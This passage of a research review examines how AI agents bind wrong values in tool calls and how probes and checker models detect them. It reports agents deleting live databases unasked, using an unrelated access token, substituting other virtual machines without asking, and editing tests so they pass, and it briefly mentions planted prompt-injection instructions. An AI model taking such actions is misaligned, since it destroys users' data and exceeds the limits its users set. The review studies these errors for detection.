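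The leaderboard's score gives no credit for asking, because it skips the turn with the missing value. Its maintainers once checked that turn but removed the check eight days later. The instruction that doubled GPT-5.4's rate of acting without the value also raised its official score on these conversations from 31.5 to 45.0 per cent. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the gain. Liu and Han closely read ten conversations that GPT-5.4 passed only with the added instruction and found no guessed values. More often, the instruction had kept it from stopping too early on a later turn. Still, a developer who relied on this score would have a reason to discourage questions.

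Models also invent values for optional fields. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with live commercial APIs. Several of the researchers work at Monid, whose service they used to reach the APIs. When models were shown all 20 fields of a search function, two of them filled in a field whose value they could not know, such as a marker for the next page of results, in every call, while five never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, apparently as a wildcard, although the schema didn't mention wildcards. When the function had only the three relevant fields, the models filled in just those three.

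Removing a value from a request has long caused this kind of error. Xiong, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo used a value that didn't match the task in 58 per cent of cases when they removed the first value from the request, compared with about 19 per cent when they changed only the naming style in the tools' results.

ParamBench gives the closest current figures for how often models use wrong values when the right ones were available. Its instances supply the information needed for the right values, yet the four frontier models got 59 to 66 per cent of the calls wrong even with three examples. Yu and colleagues report that models frequently copy the wrong field from an earlier result or the wrong item from a list. Both are misbindings, but the scores don't separate them from other mistakes, so 59 to 66 per cent is an upper limit for misbinding on this benchmark.

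### Wrong values that cause no error message

A model can also understand the request and still not know which term the software accepts. In one of Li, Guo and colleagues' searches for people by job level, "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none. Neither search produced an error. In another search, the model was supposed to write a company size range of 51 to 200 as "51,200". When the researchers wrote "51-200", the server ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. If the description doesn't give the accepted form, these mistakes aren't misbindings, because the right value wasn't available to the model.

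For fields like this, twelve models failed on all 88 attempts when the description gave only examples of the accepted terms. They made no such errors in 89 attempts when the schema contained the full list. However, of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, only 15.2 per cent had a list or any other constraint that a program could check.

The server returned an error for all 111 values that broke a checkable constraint, but it accepted 44 of 61 bad values without an error when the constraint appeared only in prose. Models detected the resulting problem in only 12 per cent of cases, and in 41 per cent they wrongly told the user that no matching records existed.

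A list of accepted values would not stop the note to Ana Lopes from going to the wrong person. Both 1042 and 1043 are valid contact numbers, so the check would have to compare the number with the person the user named.

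## Agents that act on the wrong target or write to the wrong person

When a wrong value passes the software's checks, the software acts on it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that software is a computer's file system, using 290 public reports about coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, where users report faults to a program's developers. The rest come from social media, forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. In 158 reports someone suffered confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it did any damage.

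### Wrong goals, wrong scopes and misused tools

In 130 of the reports, the model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. Zhong and colleagues sorted these actions under three labels without distinguishing task from argument, but most of their examples fit that distinction.

| Label | Reports | Examples | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleting files instead of archiving or renaming them; changing a program's tests so that they pass instead of fixing the program | Mostly the task |
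| Wrong scope | 50 | Searching the whole home directory for a file in the project; deleting all the project's code instead of only the files the agent had created | An argument |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiping a drive because of badly placed quotation marks; deleting the home directory instead of a file named "~" | The way a value is written |

The counts add up to 153 because some reports have more than one label.

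The file named "~" shows why misusing a tool can be different from misbinding. The model had the right operation and the right target, but in a command line an unprotected "~" stands for the user's home directory:

```
rm -r ~      deletes the home directory
rm -r ./~    deletes the item named "~" in the current folder
```

The 50 reports of wrong scope are the closest to misbinding, since the user had set a limit and the agent exceeded it. But the label covers only targets that are too large. Deleting one folder instead of another has no label, so the study can't show how often agents swap one target for another. The reports of wrong goals are also hard to classify. Changing the tests instead of the program could count as the right operation, editing, on the wrong file, but the agent's purpose has clearly changed as well.

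In another 28 reports, the agent's software shortened a long session and dropped an instruction from the context. If that instruction contained the user's limit and the agent then exceeds it, the error isn't misbinding, because the right value is no longer available.

These counts can't be read as error rates, because the collection has no record of the sessions that went well and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a slightly wrong edit. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but this may only reflect how many people use them. The reported errors are also unusually visible. In 83 per cent of the reports that indicate whether the user noticed the harm, the user noticed at once. In another 8 per cent, the affected user never found out, and those cases are in the data because security researchers reported them. If an agent quietly updated the wrong one of two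 similar files, the error might never appear in a collection like this.

### Two live databases

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its live database. There are accounts from both the customer and the host. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, wrote while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote for Railway, the company that hosted the database, after Railway had recovered it. The events went as follows:

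1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before they go live.
2. It found that some login credentials didn't match, and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.
4. It sent Railway a delete command with the ID of a volume. That volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

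Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Deletion was therefore the wrong task given the user's request, and any target would have been wrong.

There was a right target only relative to the agent's own plan, which was to delete a staging volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If they did share it, there was no staging-only volume to choose, and the agent was wrong about what the ID referred to. If they didn't, the agent may have had the right ID available and used the wrong one. Neither account settles this, so it is safest to describe the error as an unchecked assumption. The agent's explanation is weak evidence in any case, because the model wrote it afterwards and it may not describe what led to the command.

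In the second case the wrong value is easier to locate. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reset a developer's live database on 28 July 2026. The developer described this on Reddit, and Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) retells it in Russian with the technical details. The developer had connected the model directly to the database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The model used Prisma, a tool for managing such changes.

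To plan a change, the version of Prisma involved may need a second, disposable database, called a *shadow database*. It replays the history of earlier changes there to work out what the real database should look like. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains on Prisma's blog that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. The agent ran a command of this form:

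```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <address of the live database>
```

Prisma cleared all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Most of the content was recoverable.

Comparing two versions of a database's structure is a reasonable step in repairing it, but the agent filled a named slot with a valid address for the wrong database. This would be a textbook misbinding if the developer had set up a separate test database. Antipov's headline has the model confusing the live environment with a test one, but neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database mentions a separate test database. If there was none, the slot had no right value, and the agent should have created a database or asked for one. Madden points out that Prisma usually creates a shadow database automatically, but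 that many hosting services don't allow this, so someone has to supply an address. On the available evidence, the agent supplied the live database's address because it assumed that database was disposable. It could have learned of the danger from Prisma's documentation, which warns that using one address for both databases may delete all the data.

Madden blames such cases on the tool rather than the agent. Prisma has an interest in that view, because its new version has no shadow database. The view is still relevant to the diagnosis, since a small mistake in an argument causes a large loss when the tool erases whatever the argument names.

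eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* summarises a third case from OpenAI's safety documentation. A user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and deleted workspaces that may have contained unsaved work. The task was right and the instruction contained the right names, so this is misbinding in the wider sense. The agent doesn't seem to have confused two similar names, though, because it looked for the right machines before substituting others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

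### Acting without a task

In each of these cases, the agent could have stopped to ask but carried on. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) tests how readily agents carry on when they have no usable task. It uses three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping).

They took 400 points partway through recorded runs and replaced every statement of the task with "xxxx". They left the earlier actions, the current observation and the operating instructions unchanged. The prompt allowed the model to either act or ask the user a question. Five models each gave ten responses at every point, and the table shows how often they acted.

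| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

Some of these actions are less careless than they look. The history comes from an agent that was pursuing the real task, so it contains clues about the goal. If the agent has just picked up a phone and walked to a safe, the task is probably to put the phone in the safe. Other actions only gather information, which would be useful whatever the task was.

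But models also made choices that the history couldn't justify. In one WebShop run, the agent had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the prompt didn't state the user's goal, then treated its own earlier click as evidence that the user wanted grey, "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)", and bought the curtains.

Models often acted even when they recognised that something was missing. DeepSeek acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 of those responses it acknowledged that it lacked the user's requirements. GPT-5.4, which judged the responses, classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. GPT-5.6-Sol seldom acknowledged the problem, but it also returned much less of its reasoning, typically about 100 characters compared with DeepSeek's 3,000, so the two models can't be compared on this point.

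Liu and colleagues then separated points at which the context suggests a specific next step from points at which the agent still has to choose an object, destination or procedure. Having picked up an object and arrived at a closed safe, for example, an agent has an obvious next step, which is to open it. An agent that has picked up the object but not gone anywhere still has to choose a destination. GPT-5.6-Sol acted at the following rates:

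| Simulation | A next step is suggested (%) | A choice is still open (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.7 | 28.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 60.2 | 1.8 |
| WebShop | 100.0 | 89.2 |

GPT-5.6-Sol asks when it has no obvious way to continue, at least outside WebShop. The smaller models often don't, and Qwen3-8B acted 95.4 per cent of the time in ALFWorld even when a choice was open. The size of the contrast is somewhat uncertain because Liu and colleagues settled the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld groups through exploratory sorting and later human review. They fixed the WebShop groups before generating any responses, and the gap there is much smaller.

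A task of "xxxx" is an extreme case, so the same paper also tests whole episodes with incomplete or contradictory tasks. In ScienceWorld, for example, a rule that assigned one result to a red box and another to a green box might be changed to say only "the box" for both. The agent could ask a question, and it received the full task if the question concerned the missing requirement. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate still fell from 84 to 52 per cent. In 62 matched episodes it succeeded with the full task but failed with the altered one, and in 59 of those it never asked.

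Not asking was sometimes sensible. ALFWorld's damaged tasks were often just keywords, such as "kettle shelf", which still give the object and the destination. GPT-5.6-Sol asked no questions there, and its success rate fell only from 94.7 to 90 per cent. Across all three simulations, the five models asked nothing in 82 per cent of the episodes where the task was damaged and they had a chance to ask.

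### Keeping the old action under a new task

An agent with no task can only guess at the target. To find out whether a clearly stated task controls the choice, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a different one. The test works like this:

1. Take a point in a recorded run, and note what the agent did next. Suppose that it chose blue on a product page.
2. Replace the task with one for which that action is wrong, such as buying the same product in red. Leave everything else in the prompt unchanged.
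3. Replay the run to check that the agent could still complete the new task from that point.
4. Have the model respond five times, and count how often it repeats the recorded action.

They built 458 such cases and used them to test seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, before and during training on recorded runs. The table shows how often four of the models repeated the old action before training and after 800 training steps.

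| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation. Part of the rise could come from better formatting, because a response that the software can't read counts as not repeating the action, and an untrained model may give more of those. But the rate also rose in the same 20 combinations between step 20 and step 800, so early improvements in format can't account for all of it.

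WebShop isolates the argument best, because its old and new tasks specify the same product, category and price limit and differ in only one option, such as the colour. Both values are available, so a model that keeps the old one has misbound the argument even by the narrow definition. After training, the seven models kept the old value in 7.7 to 22.9 per cent of responses. These are small models, tested at points chosen because the context favours the old value, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary shopping.

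Liu and colleagues suggest that training on correct demonstrations has this effect because a model can often predict a demonstrated action in two ways. It can check what the task requires, or it can continue a familiar sequence in which a purchase follows the selection of options. Both predict the recorded action, so the training doesn't particularly favor the first.

Their measurements of attention fit this explanation. For each simulation, they fed the models the same 500 prompts and responses at each stage of training, and averaged the attention from the response to each token of the task. That attention declined overall, while attention to the current observation increased. The decline alone doesn't prove that the models used the task less, because later tokens can carry information about it. The replacement test is better evidence because it measures what the models did. Liu and colleagues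 also propose a training loss, TPNLL, to make actions depend more on the task.

Training an agent to restate its task before acting does not always stop it from repeating old actions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on runs in which GPT-5.4 restated the task at every step, but the trained model repeated old actions more often at step 800 than at step 20. In one case, the new task was to put two cellphones in a safe. The agent was standing at a drawer, holding one phone, and could have gone to the safe. It correctly restated the task, including the safe, and then put the phone in the drawer.

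This resembles the conversation in which Hermes-4 concluded that the answer should be "USA" and then wrote "EU". But Liu and colleagues print only part of the agent's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the agent lost track of the destination or found some reason to use the drawer first.

### Messages to the wrong person

Messages sent to the wrong person are harder to study from public reports than deleted databases. A note that goes to Ana Lima instead of Ana Lopes produces no error, and the user may not find out unless Lima or Lopes mentions it. Zhong and colleagues' collection covers only files. It includes leaks of passwords and other secrets, which make up 17 per cent of the harmful operations in the incidents and demonstrated attacks, but these leaks didn't necessarily happen because the agent mixed up two people. In 21 of the 290 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker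 had planted in material such as a web page, and when an attack of this kind makes an agent send out a secret, the attacker chooses the recipient.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri's experiment with confusable names and documents comes closer, but its error rate counts wrong people and wrong documents together, so it doesn't show how often agents choose the wrong recipient in email, messaging or payments.

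Liu and colleagues' replacement method could isolate binding errors. An experimenter would change only the name in the instruction, from Ana Lima to Ana Lopes, and keep the contacts, the message and the earlier conversation the same. If the agent still wrote to Ana Lima, it would have misbound the recipient. Email and payments would need separate tests, because an email address often contains the person's name and an account number doesn't.

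## Detecting a wrong argument before the action

Once an agent has sent the note to Ana Lima, nobody can take it back. A useful check therefore has to catch the wrong value after the model chooses it and before the software acts on it. Researchers have looked for these errors in the model's internal activity, where the right value may still be present, and in the record of what the user and the tools supplied.

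### Wrong answers that leave the right value readable

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured how often a model gives the wrong value while a probe can still recover the right one. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun's task. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so a model couldn't have learned them in training. They split each run's 600 prompts equally between training the probe, choosing the layer and testing.

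Two models made too few errors to analyse. In the other 14, the probe recovered the right value for an average of 32 per cent of the prompts that the model got wrong. That is 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5 per cent expected from picking one of the eight listed values at random. The rate ranged from 8 per cent in Pythia-410M to 65 per cent in OPT-1.3B. The probe therefore fails to recover the right value for most errors in a typical model, but it succeeds for most errors in a few models.

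A probe could beat guessing without representing any pairing, for instance by favouring the last value in the list. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe whose output didn't depend on the question would be right one time in eight, and the probes' accuracy was higher than that by 0.371 on average. This control includes prompts that the model answers correctly, so for an accurate model it reveals little about errors. Pythia-1.4B is more informative because it answered only 26 per cent of the test prompts correctly, yet its probe gave the right value for the noun in question 71 per cent of the time. The probe must therefore often have found the right value when the model didn't give it.

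To turn this into an alarm, Ravulapalli and colleagues compare the probe's value with the model's answer:

```
score = + (probe's confidence)   if the probe and the model give the same value
        − (probe's confidence)   if they give different values
```

If the model answers "Lima" and the probe gives "Lopes" with a confidence of 0.9, the score is −0.9, which is a strong warning. The sign is needed because the probe can assign high confidence to a value that the model did not give. Without the sign, the probe's confidence predicted errors no better than the model's own confidence.

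With the sign, the score's AUROC for telling errors from correct answers was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, but only 0.025 higher than that of entropy (confidence interval −0.025 to 0.078). Entropy needs no probe, so it isn't clear that the probe is worth the extra work. Results also varied greatly between models. Compared with the model's confidence, the score's AUROC was 0.269 higher in Pythia-1.4B and 0.053 lower in Pythia-410M, where the probe could barely read the values.

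The probe did still work after some changes. On six models, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept it fixed while they changed the vocabulary, the text between the list and the question, or the amount of that text. It outperformed the model's confidence by an average of 0.100. When they made two changes at once, it did worse than confidence on one of the six models.

### Pushing the model towards the right value

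The probe's value can also be a steering target. Ravulapalli and colleagues add a vector only when the probe and the model disagree. The vector points from the average state for the model's answer to the average state for the probe's value. They tested this on eight models, with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like text before the question. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Right answers kept (%) |
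|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 93 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 94 |

Steering improved all eight models, by 0.168 on average, but it also turned 3 to 36 per cent of the correct answers into wrong ones. For an accurate model, this nearly cancels the benefit. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, steering corrected about 5.7 per cent of all answers but made about 5.3 per cent wrong.

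Random vectors of the same length corrected far fewer errors, so the direction of the vector matters. The choice of layer matters too. In DeepSeek-Coder, even a vector aimed at the known right answer corrected only 18 per cent of errors, so a better probe would not have helped much. It is less clear whether steering restores the link between the noun and its value, since the added vector may only make a particular word more likely. Anyone who only wanted the better answer could use the probe's value directly.

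The probe does poorly on the errors Pythia-1.4B makes when a later instruction replaces an earlier pairing, or when a pairing applies only within a stated part of the prompt. It found the right value in 31 and 28 per cent of these errors respectively, which Ravulapalli and colleagues describe as close to guessing among the listed values. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt didn't make the model more accurate. This matters for agents because a user may replace an earlier instruction, for example by writing "send it to Ana Lima" and then "sorry, I meant Ana Lopes".

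Other researchers have found errors that a probe can detect but steering can't correct. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, trained probes to predict wrong answers to 500 trivia questions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then steered along the probe's direction at six strengths, and none of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a single answer. Their method helps explain the failure, because they used one direction for all questions, from wrong answers in general to right ones, and such a direction can't specify which name or date is correct. The model also may not have known the answer, whereas in a binding task the prompt contains it.

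*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap on a medical task. A probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Adjusting the internal features associated with hazards corrected none of the model's errors. Another steering method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made 4 of 65 correct detections wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues didn't rerun either task, so it is unknown whether their method works better or binding errors are easier to correct.

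Roy and colleagues also found that in the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its finished answer predicted errors better than the probe did. But the probe could give a warning before the model wrote anything. This advantage is smaller for tool calls, because software can hold a finished call while it checks the values.

### No value, or the wrong one

An alarm is more useful if it indicates what kind of error has occurred. In their tests of recall across filler text, Karim and colleagues tell two kinds apart using the model's scores for the next token:

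```
gate gap  = highest score of any possible value
            − highest score of any other token

value gap = score of the right value
            − highest score of any other possible value
```

If the gate gap is negative, the model is about to write something that isn't a possible value. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model has identified the kind of answer needed but is about to give the wrong value. A program that has the list of possible values can compute the gate gap while the model runs. Computing the value gap requires the right answer, so it is useful for testing but can't detect errors in use.

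The balance between the two errors depends on the filler. With 1,024 tokens of filler that contained the competing word 12 times, 97 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were wrong values. When the filler was a single token repeated 1,024 times, none were. The high rates of wrong values in these experiments are therefore partly due to filler that Karim and colleagues designed to produce them.

Restating the correct pairing every 128 tokens within the filler before the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400, but restating doesn't always work this well. In a harder task, a key received several values in turn and the question asked for the first. With 1,024 tokens of filler after each assignment, restating raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.3 to 91.5 per cent. With 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose only from 0 to 0.3 per cent, because the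 model had largely stopped giving possible values. On a more natural task about notes, also with 2,048 tokens, restating raised accuracy from 82 to 100 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and from 43 to 60 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Karim and colleagues restated the right value, which a deployed system wouldn't know. Ravulapalli and colleagues instead restated whatever value the probe recovered. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, though the most accurate model got 5 points worse. In DeepSeek-Coder, where steering had done little, accuracy rose from 28 to 69 per cent. Restating a wrong value in the same format lowered accuracy, so the gain depended on which value was restated. An agent can still act wrongly after a correct restatement. Qwen3-8B restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put one in a drawer.

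### Probes on tool calls

The experiments above use artificial lists and one-word answers. Yeats and colleagues instead used the Berkeley tool calls whose errors they had classified. They recorded the model's state at the last token of each finished call and trained a probe to separate wrong calls from right ones. They tested 18 models but excluded those with the highest error rates, around 20 per cent or more, from the probe analysis.

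At most layers, the AUROC was above 0.80 for most models. It was highest in the middle to late layers, and about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. A baseline that used only the average probability of the call's tokens scored 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones. Each model's test set had about 225 calls, which at a typical error rate of 10 to 15 per cent contain only about 20 to 35 errors, so small differences between models are unreliable.

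A probe would be of limited use if it only recognised the kinds of error it was trained on. Yeats and colleagues therefore trained probes on wrong values, missing fields and syntax errors, then tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and type errors. They also swapped the two groups. The AUROC was above 0.75 for many models in both directions, which suggests that the probes partly detect something common to incorrect calls.

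Changing the dataset lowered the probes' scores more. Probes trained and tested on the second dataset, which has about 35,800 requests, scored between 0.92 and 0.98, though slightly lower when the only errors were wrong values. When Yeats and colleagues trained a probe for wrong values on one dataset and tested it on the other, the AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75.

Training a model for tool use might also make its errors harder to detect. Probes scored 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B but 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes 3, which was trained for tool calls from the same base model. However, nearly four fifths of Llama's errors were type errors, which may be easier to detect than well-formed but wrong values.

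An earlier experiment, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), used only the last layer. For GPT-OSS-20B, it reports that 86 per cent of the probe's alarms were real but that the probe caught only 53 per cent of the errors. The best layer may also depend on the kind of error. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) trains separate probes for problems with the choice of tool and with the names of its arguments. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, problems with the choice of tool were clearest at layer 51. Problems with argument names generally became clearest later, and the probes detected them less accurately. This fits the order found in word problems, where models plan the operation before they insert the numbers, although the probes tested the names of arguments rather than their values.

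Yu and colleagues use a probe to read the model's state just before it writes each value, because an alarm for a whole call doesn't identify which value is wrong. On ParamBench, their benchmark of cloud-network calls, the probe predicted whether a value would be correct with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability of the value's tokens. On NESTFUL, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and colleagues conclude that each domain needs its own probe, which means someone has to label correct and incorrect calls in that domain first.

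Checking each value separately also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a call has ten correct values and the probe has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one. If these mistakes are independent, the probe will flag at least one value in about 40 per cent of such calls (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Yu and colleagues also used the probe to choose among several sampled versions of a call, or among the individual values in them. For models without extra training, this raised the share of entirely correct calls by an average of 4.2 percentage points. They used the probe's scores to select training data as well.

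### Tracing a value to its source

Probes need access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. Checks from outside use the request, the tools' descriptions and the results of earlier calls. The simplest is to ask a second language model whether the proposed call is right. She and colleagues break that question into three stages and stop the call if any of them fails:

1. Is the tool relevant to the step that the agent is trying to complete?
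2. Does every value that should come from the context have a source there, and would the call as a whole complete the step?
3. Does the context leave only one reasonable action?

They compared this method, ProvenanceGuard, with a single general question and with one prompt covering all three stages. WorkBench contains runs in which an agent used a wrong tool or value, and the cases from Agent-SafetyBench are mostly requests that lack necessary information. The figures are averages over 11 models used as the checker.

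| Check | WorkBench: errors missed (%) | WorkBench: successful runs stopped (%) | Agent-SafetyBench: errors missed (%) | Agent-SafetyBench: good runs stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general question | 32.4 | 31.2 | 44.3 | 10.9 |
| One prompt on sources | 20.9 | 36.8 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Three stages | 18.7 | 13.0 | 2.1 | 14.5 |

The WorkBench results are more relevant to misbinding, and there the three stages improve error detection mainly when the checker is a weaker model. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they mostly reduce unnecessary interruptions. With GPT-5 as the checker, the three stages stopped far fewer successful runs than the general question, 13.2 per cent against 45.2, but missed more errors, 7.4 per cent against 2.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

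The three stages took an average of 3.6 model calls and cost about one cent per case, compared with a third of a cent for the general question. To limit this overhead, ProvenanceGuard checks only tools that change something, such as by sending email or editing files. It also assumes the agent's plan is correct, so a call that carries out a mistaken plan can pass. Neither benchmark in this experiment included the agents' plans, so GPT-5 had to reconstruct them.

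### A source for the wrong value

A wrong value can still come from a valid source. Contact number 1043 is in the user's contacts, so a checker that searches for support for the number will find Ana Lima. The second stage also checks whether the call would complete the step, which should catch the mismatch with "Ana Lopes", but only if the checker doesn't stop once it has found the number.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Judges Follow the Reference* that this is a real risk. They took 59 wrong values that came from parts of the record the checkers couldn't see, then showed the checkers the passages those values came from. Each passage seemed to support the call because it contained the value, but it didn't show that the value belonged there. Three of the four checkers then accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 values. The largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only 2.

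Checkers can also reject correct values. To save space, many systems give them only part of a long tool result. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a search for rental cars returned 8,560 characters, and the checkers received only the first 1,000. The agent had chosen the right car, but its ID came later in the text, so all four checkers rejected the choice.

Ma and colleagues tested this systematically by moving one value from each of 257 requests into an earlier tool result. Each result listed eight entries, and the request described which one to use. The checkers' AUROC was between 0.92 and nearly 1 when the right entry was in the part of the text they received, but fell to between 0.40 and 0.49 when that entry was cut off. In the second case, the checkers generally rated a wrong value in the remaining text above the right one. When three of them received the full text, their AUROC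 rose to at least 0.98.

Ma and colleagues propose having a separate model read the full record, without seeing the proposed call, and write down what the value should be and where it comes from. The checker then compares this value with the agent's. For the note, the separate model would look up Ana Lopes and arrive at 1042, and the comparison would show that 1043 is wrong. On the 257 requests with the right entry hidden, the method raised all four checkers' scores to between 0.984 and 0.996.

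Much of that gain must come from access to the full text, since three checkers did about as well when they read it themselves. Default values are a better test of the written reference, because the checkers could already see them in the tool's description but often rejected them. Restating the default changed acceptance by at most 6 points, but when the reference explained why the default applied, the checkers accepted 73 to 88 per cent of these values. These rates are optimistic because Ma and colleagues measured them only on cases where the reference had correctly concluded that the default applied. The method also improved the overall AUROC of every checker they tested on three benchmarks. But if the model that writes the reference confuses the same two contacts as the agent did, the checker will approve the error.

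Some values are best checked against the environment. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a tool that compares a coding agent's command with the state of the computer before the command runs. In one example, an agent's search command had "100" where a file name belonged, and StateMirror found no file with that name. This check catches a value in the wrong slot when the value makes no sense there, but it wouldn't catch a command that names the live database instead of a test one, because both exist.

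### Critics that explain the error

After an alarm, the system can prevent harm by stopping the call or by giving the agent a chance to correct it. In *ToolCritic*, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to help the agent correct its calls. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet insert errors into correct conversations, with 300 examples for each of eight kinds of error, including wrong required arguments and wrong optional arguments. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to name and explain the error. On conversations with inserted errors, the critic caught about 90 per cent of the errors, and about 80 per cent of its alarms were real.

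They then let three assistants from 2024 revise their responses. The table shows the share of conversations in which the assistant made every necessary call correctly and took no unnecessary action.

| Assistant | No feedback (%) | Reviews its own response (%) | Critic names the kind of error (%) | Critic also explains it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
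| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 10.2 |

Llama's results are unreliable because they differed so much between its two runs. For Claude, the explanation accounts for more than half of the gain. Hamad and colleagues point out that an assistant that has called a tool too early may need only that feedback, but one that has used a wrong argument needs feedback that identifies the argument. Self-review helped Claude slightly and made the other two models worse. Current models are much better at tool calls, so their gains may not be the same size. The critic was also trained on a fixed set of 40 tools, and Hamad and colleagues don't claim that it works on others.

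### How many alarms are real

Most tool calls are correct, so even a good detector can produce mainly false alarms. Suppose that 5 per cent of calls contain an error, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of the errors but also flags 20 per cent of the correct calls. In 1,000 calls:

```
wrong calls      50      flagged:  0.90 × 50  =  45
correct calls   950      flagged:  0.20 × 950 = 190

real alarms / all alarms = 45 / (45 + 190) = 45 / 235 = 19%
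```

About four in five alarms would be false, and measured detectors give results in the same range. Yeats and colleagues set their probes to catch 90 per cent of errors. At that setting, the probes also flagged about 34 per cent of correct calls for the largest models and 50 to 60 per cent for those with about 8 billion parameters. The table applies these rates, and those from WorkBench, to 1,000 cases of which 5 per cent are wrong.

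| Detector | Errors caught (%) | Correct cases flagged (%) | Real alarms / all alarms | Share real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90 | 20 | 45 / 235 | 19 |
| Probe, 70-billion-parameter models | 90 | 34 | 45 / 368 | 12 |
| Probe, 8-billion-parameter models | 90 | 55 | 45 / 568 | 8 |
| One general question to a language model | 67.6 | 31.2 | 34 / 330 | 10 |
| ProvenanceGuard | 81.3 | 13.0 | 41 / 164 | 25 |

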